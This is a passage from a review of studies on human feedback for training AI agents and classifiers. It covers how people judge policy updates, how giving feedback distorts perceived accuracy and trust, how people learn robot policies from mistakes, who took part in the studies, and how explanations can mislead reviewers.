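Later work has developed parts of this approach. Merker and colleagues cite MAPLE, a 2025 system by Mahmud and others that uses language models to choose preference questions and make them easier to answer. In Merker and colleagues' own studies, people compared or demonstrated paths but didn't judge the robot's account of its reward. Chouliaras and colleagues list explaining the reward model as future work. It is therefore still an open question whether people can reliably recognise a wrong explanation of a reward.

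### Showing people what changed

The last step of the loop is to show experts the result of their feedback. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, recruited 308 people online and analysed data from 280. Participants watched an agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid, and corrected actions they disagreed with. The software then proposed a new policy. Over five rounds, each group received one of four kinds of information:

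- a notice that the agent had been updated, with no choice about accepting it (69 people)
- the old and new policies side by side on the board where the person had given feedback (62)
- the two policies on a random board (76)
- the two policies on the board where their scores differed most (73)

Although the researchers told participants that updates could make the agent worse, people who saw the same board again still tended to accept them. When the new policy was no better on average across 18 boards, they correctly kept the old one only 42 percent of the time. People who saw the most contrasting board did so 73 percent of the time, and they also ended up with better agents than people who saw random boards or no demonstration.

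When an update helped the agent on a board, people who saw that same board again recognised the improvement 90 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the contrast group. They also felt more strongly that they could see how their feedback had changed the agent, but they were worse at judging whether it had improved overall, so an expert's sense of understanding an update seems to be a poor guide to its quality.

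The analysis appears to count each round as a separate observation, although one person could contribute five, so the evidence on accuracy is slightly weaker than the statistics suggest. The method for choosing a board is also hard to use in practice, because the software found the most contrasting board by using the true scoring rule, which developers who need human feedback usually don't have. That board can also mislead people. If a new policy scores 1 point more on 17 boards and 10 points less on one, it is better overall, but the demonstration would show the one board where it is worse.

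The software chose the new policy from six that the researchers had trained beforehand. It selected the one that agreed most with the person's corrections, so the corrections did not train the agent. The demonstration therefore compared two policies that might differ in many ways. Even if the corrections had retrained the agent, a side-by-side comparison would show that its behaviour had changed but not which correction had changed it.

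### Giving feedback can distort people's impressions

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) studied classifiers rather than reinforcement learning agents. The classifiers were right 80 percent of the time throughout and never learned from the feedback, although the researchers told some participants that the classifiers did.

In the first experiment, 107 people checked whether a program had found the faces in photographs. Some only marked each result right or wrong, while others also redrew the boxes around the faces. People who redrew boxes were more likely to think the program had got worse. Believing it was learning from them made no difference.

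The paper's abstract also says that giving feedback lowered trust, but this experiment found no significant effect on trust. The difference in estimated accuracy also fell just short of significance. The claim about trust rests mainly on the team's 2020 study, which supplied part of the data for the new experiment.

In the other two experiments, 144 online workers and 94 computing students checked a program that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science. The program showed the five words that had contributed most to its decision, and some participants could change the list. Giving feedback had no significant effect on participants' trust in the program or their estimates of its accuracy. Those estimates rose over the session in every group, whereas they had fallen in the face experiment.

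Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting obvious errors makes them memorable, while choosing relevant words feels more like shaping the program to one's own way of thinking. But the text program, unlike the face program, also explained its decisions, and those explanations may have made an unchanging program look as if it were improving. Either way, an expert's impression that an agent has improved after their corrections needs checking against its measured performance.

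### Learning a policy from its mistakes

People might give better corrections if they could predict what the agent will do. Narayan (2025) tried to teach this skill in the thesis *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*. Here the person learns the robot's policy, whereas usually the robot learns from the person.

Participants watched a robot taxi deliver packages on a grid, where driving through mud carried a penalty. One group then predicted its route on new grids. A second group also explained their predictions. A third group saw a wrong route, explained the error and corrected it. Narayan chose wrong routes that reflected misunderstandings that were common in an earlier study, such as thinking that the penalty for mud was smaller than it was. Participants also learned the policy of a second robot, which could ride a skateboard.

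Of the 39 participants, 30 returned for a second test about a day later. The results didn't statistically support any of the six hypotheses. The two groups that wrote explanations improved slightly between the tests while the group that wrote none got worse, but the difference was far from significant. The abstract nevertheless presents it as a sign of better retention. The trend is even harder to interpret because five of the 13 people who explained only their own predictions didn't return, compared with two in each of the other groups.

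### Who took part

The table sets the main positive results beside the null ones.

| Study | Participants | Significant benefits | No significant benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merker and colleagues, demonstrations | 12 | Better learned reward, given the assumption about attention | Workload, preference for explanations |
| Merker and colleagues, comparisons | 12 | Better learned reward, easier questions, lower workload | Sense of expressing what the robot needed, preference for explanations |
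| Solomon and colleagues | 280 | Better overall judgement of updates | Satisfaction with the demonstrations |
| Honeycutt and colleagues | 345 | None from giving feedback | Trust, estimated accuracy |
| Narayan | 39 | None | Prediction, retention, perceived understanding, mental effort |
| Chouliaras and colleagues | 0 | Not tested with people | Not tested with people |
| Mahmud and colleagues | 0 | Not tested with people | Not tested with people |

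None of the 688 participants in these studies were recruited as domain experts. Both Merker and colleagues and Solomon and colleagues also told participants what counted as good behaviour. This let them measure mistakes, but participants didn't have to decide what good behaviour is, which is a harder part of an expert's job. An experienced instructor might be harder to mislead than an online volunteer, or might trust a familiar-sounding explanation too quickly.

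### When explanations make feedback worse

A convincing explanation can change a person's judgement whether or not the explanation is right. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that arguments written by language models swayed how plausible raters found an answer, even though all the raters had at least an undergraduate degree. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people who classified news articles were more confident and changed their decisions more often when an AI's suggested label came with a detailed explanation instead of a brief one. The suggested labels also sometimes differed between the two conditions, so the added detail may not be the only cause.

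Suppose a heat map wrongly suggests that the car braked for a cyclist, and a reviewer therefore prefers that clip. If the training log records the preference but not the map, an investigator may attribute the preference to the reviewer's own judgment rather than to the software's error.

Explanations may also alter labels by changing what people believe about the agent. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment in which changing participants' beliefs about the agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences between videos from a driving simulator. For example, a reviewer who thinks the car can't merge safely may prefer a clip in which it waits. An explanation that makes the car seem more capable could reverse that choice without changing the reviewer's idea of good driving.

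Asking people whether an explanation helped won't reliably reveal these problems. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to compare paths by partial return, participants rated the helpfulness of the explanations 5.8 out of 7, but rated how often they agreed with the rule only 4.2.

Misplaced trust can leave errors uncorrected. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked entries that an AI had filled in from tables of emissions data. Those with less favourable attitudes to AI were more accurate, mainly because they missed fewer of its errors. More than half of the participants hadn't answered the attitude survey, so this finding is only suggestive. Requiring people to correct the errors they found was associated with a small increase in accuracy, from 66 to 68 percent.

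Such requirements also take effort. Some of Narayan's participants wrote very short or nonsensical explanations, even though most faced only a few tests. Simple comparisons are less physically tiring than guiding a robot arm by hand. In Merker and colleagues' studies, physical demand ratings averaged 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for demonstrations, but workload scores showed no clear difference once physical demand was left out. If each of the 256 choices that Mahmud and colleagues used for neural networks took a person 20 seconds, one round would take about 85 minutes. Solomon and colleagues and Honeycutt and colleagues ran sessions that typically took 11 to 25 minutes, which is too short to test whether experts would keep reading explanations carefully over weeks of training.
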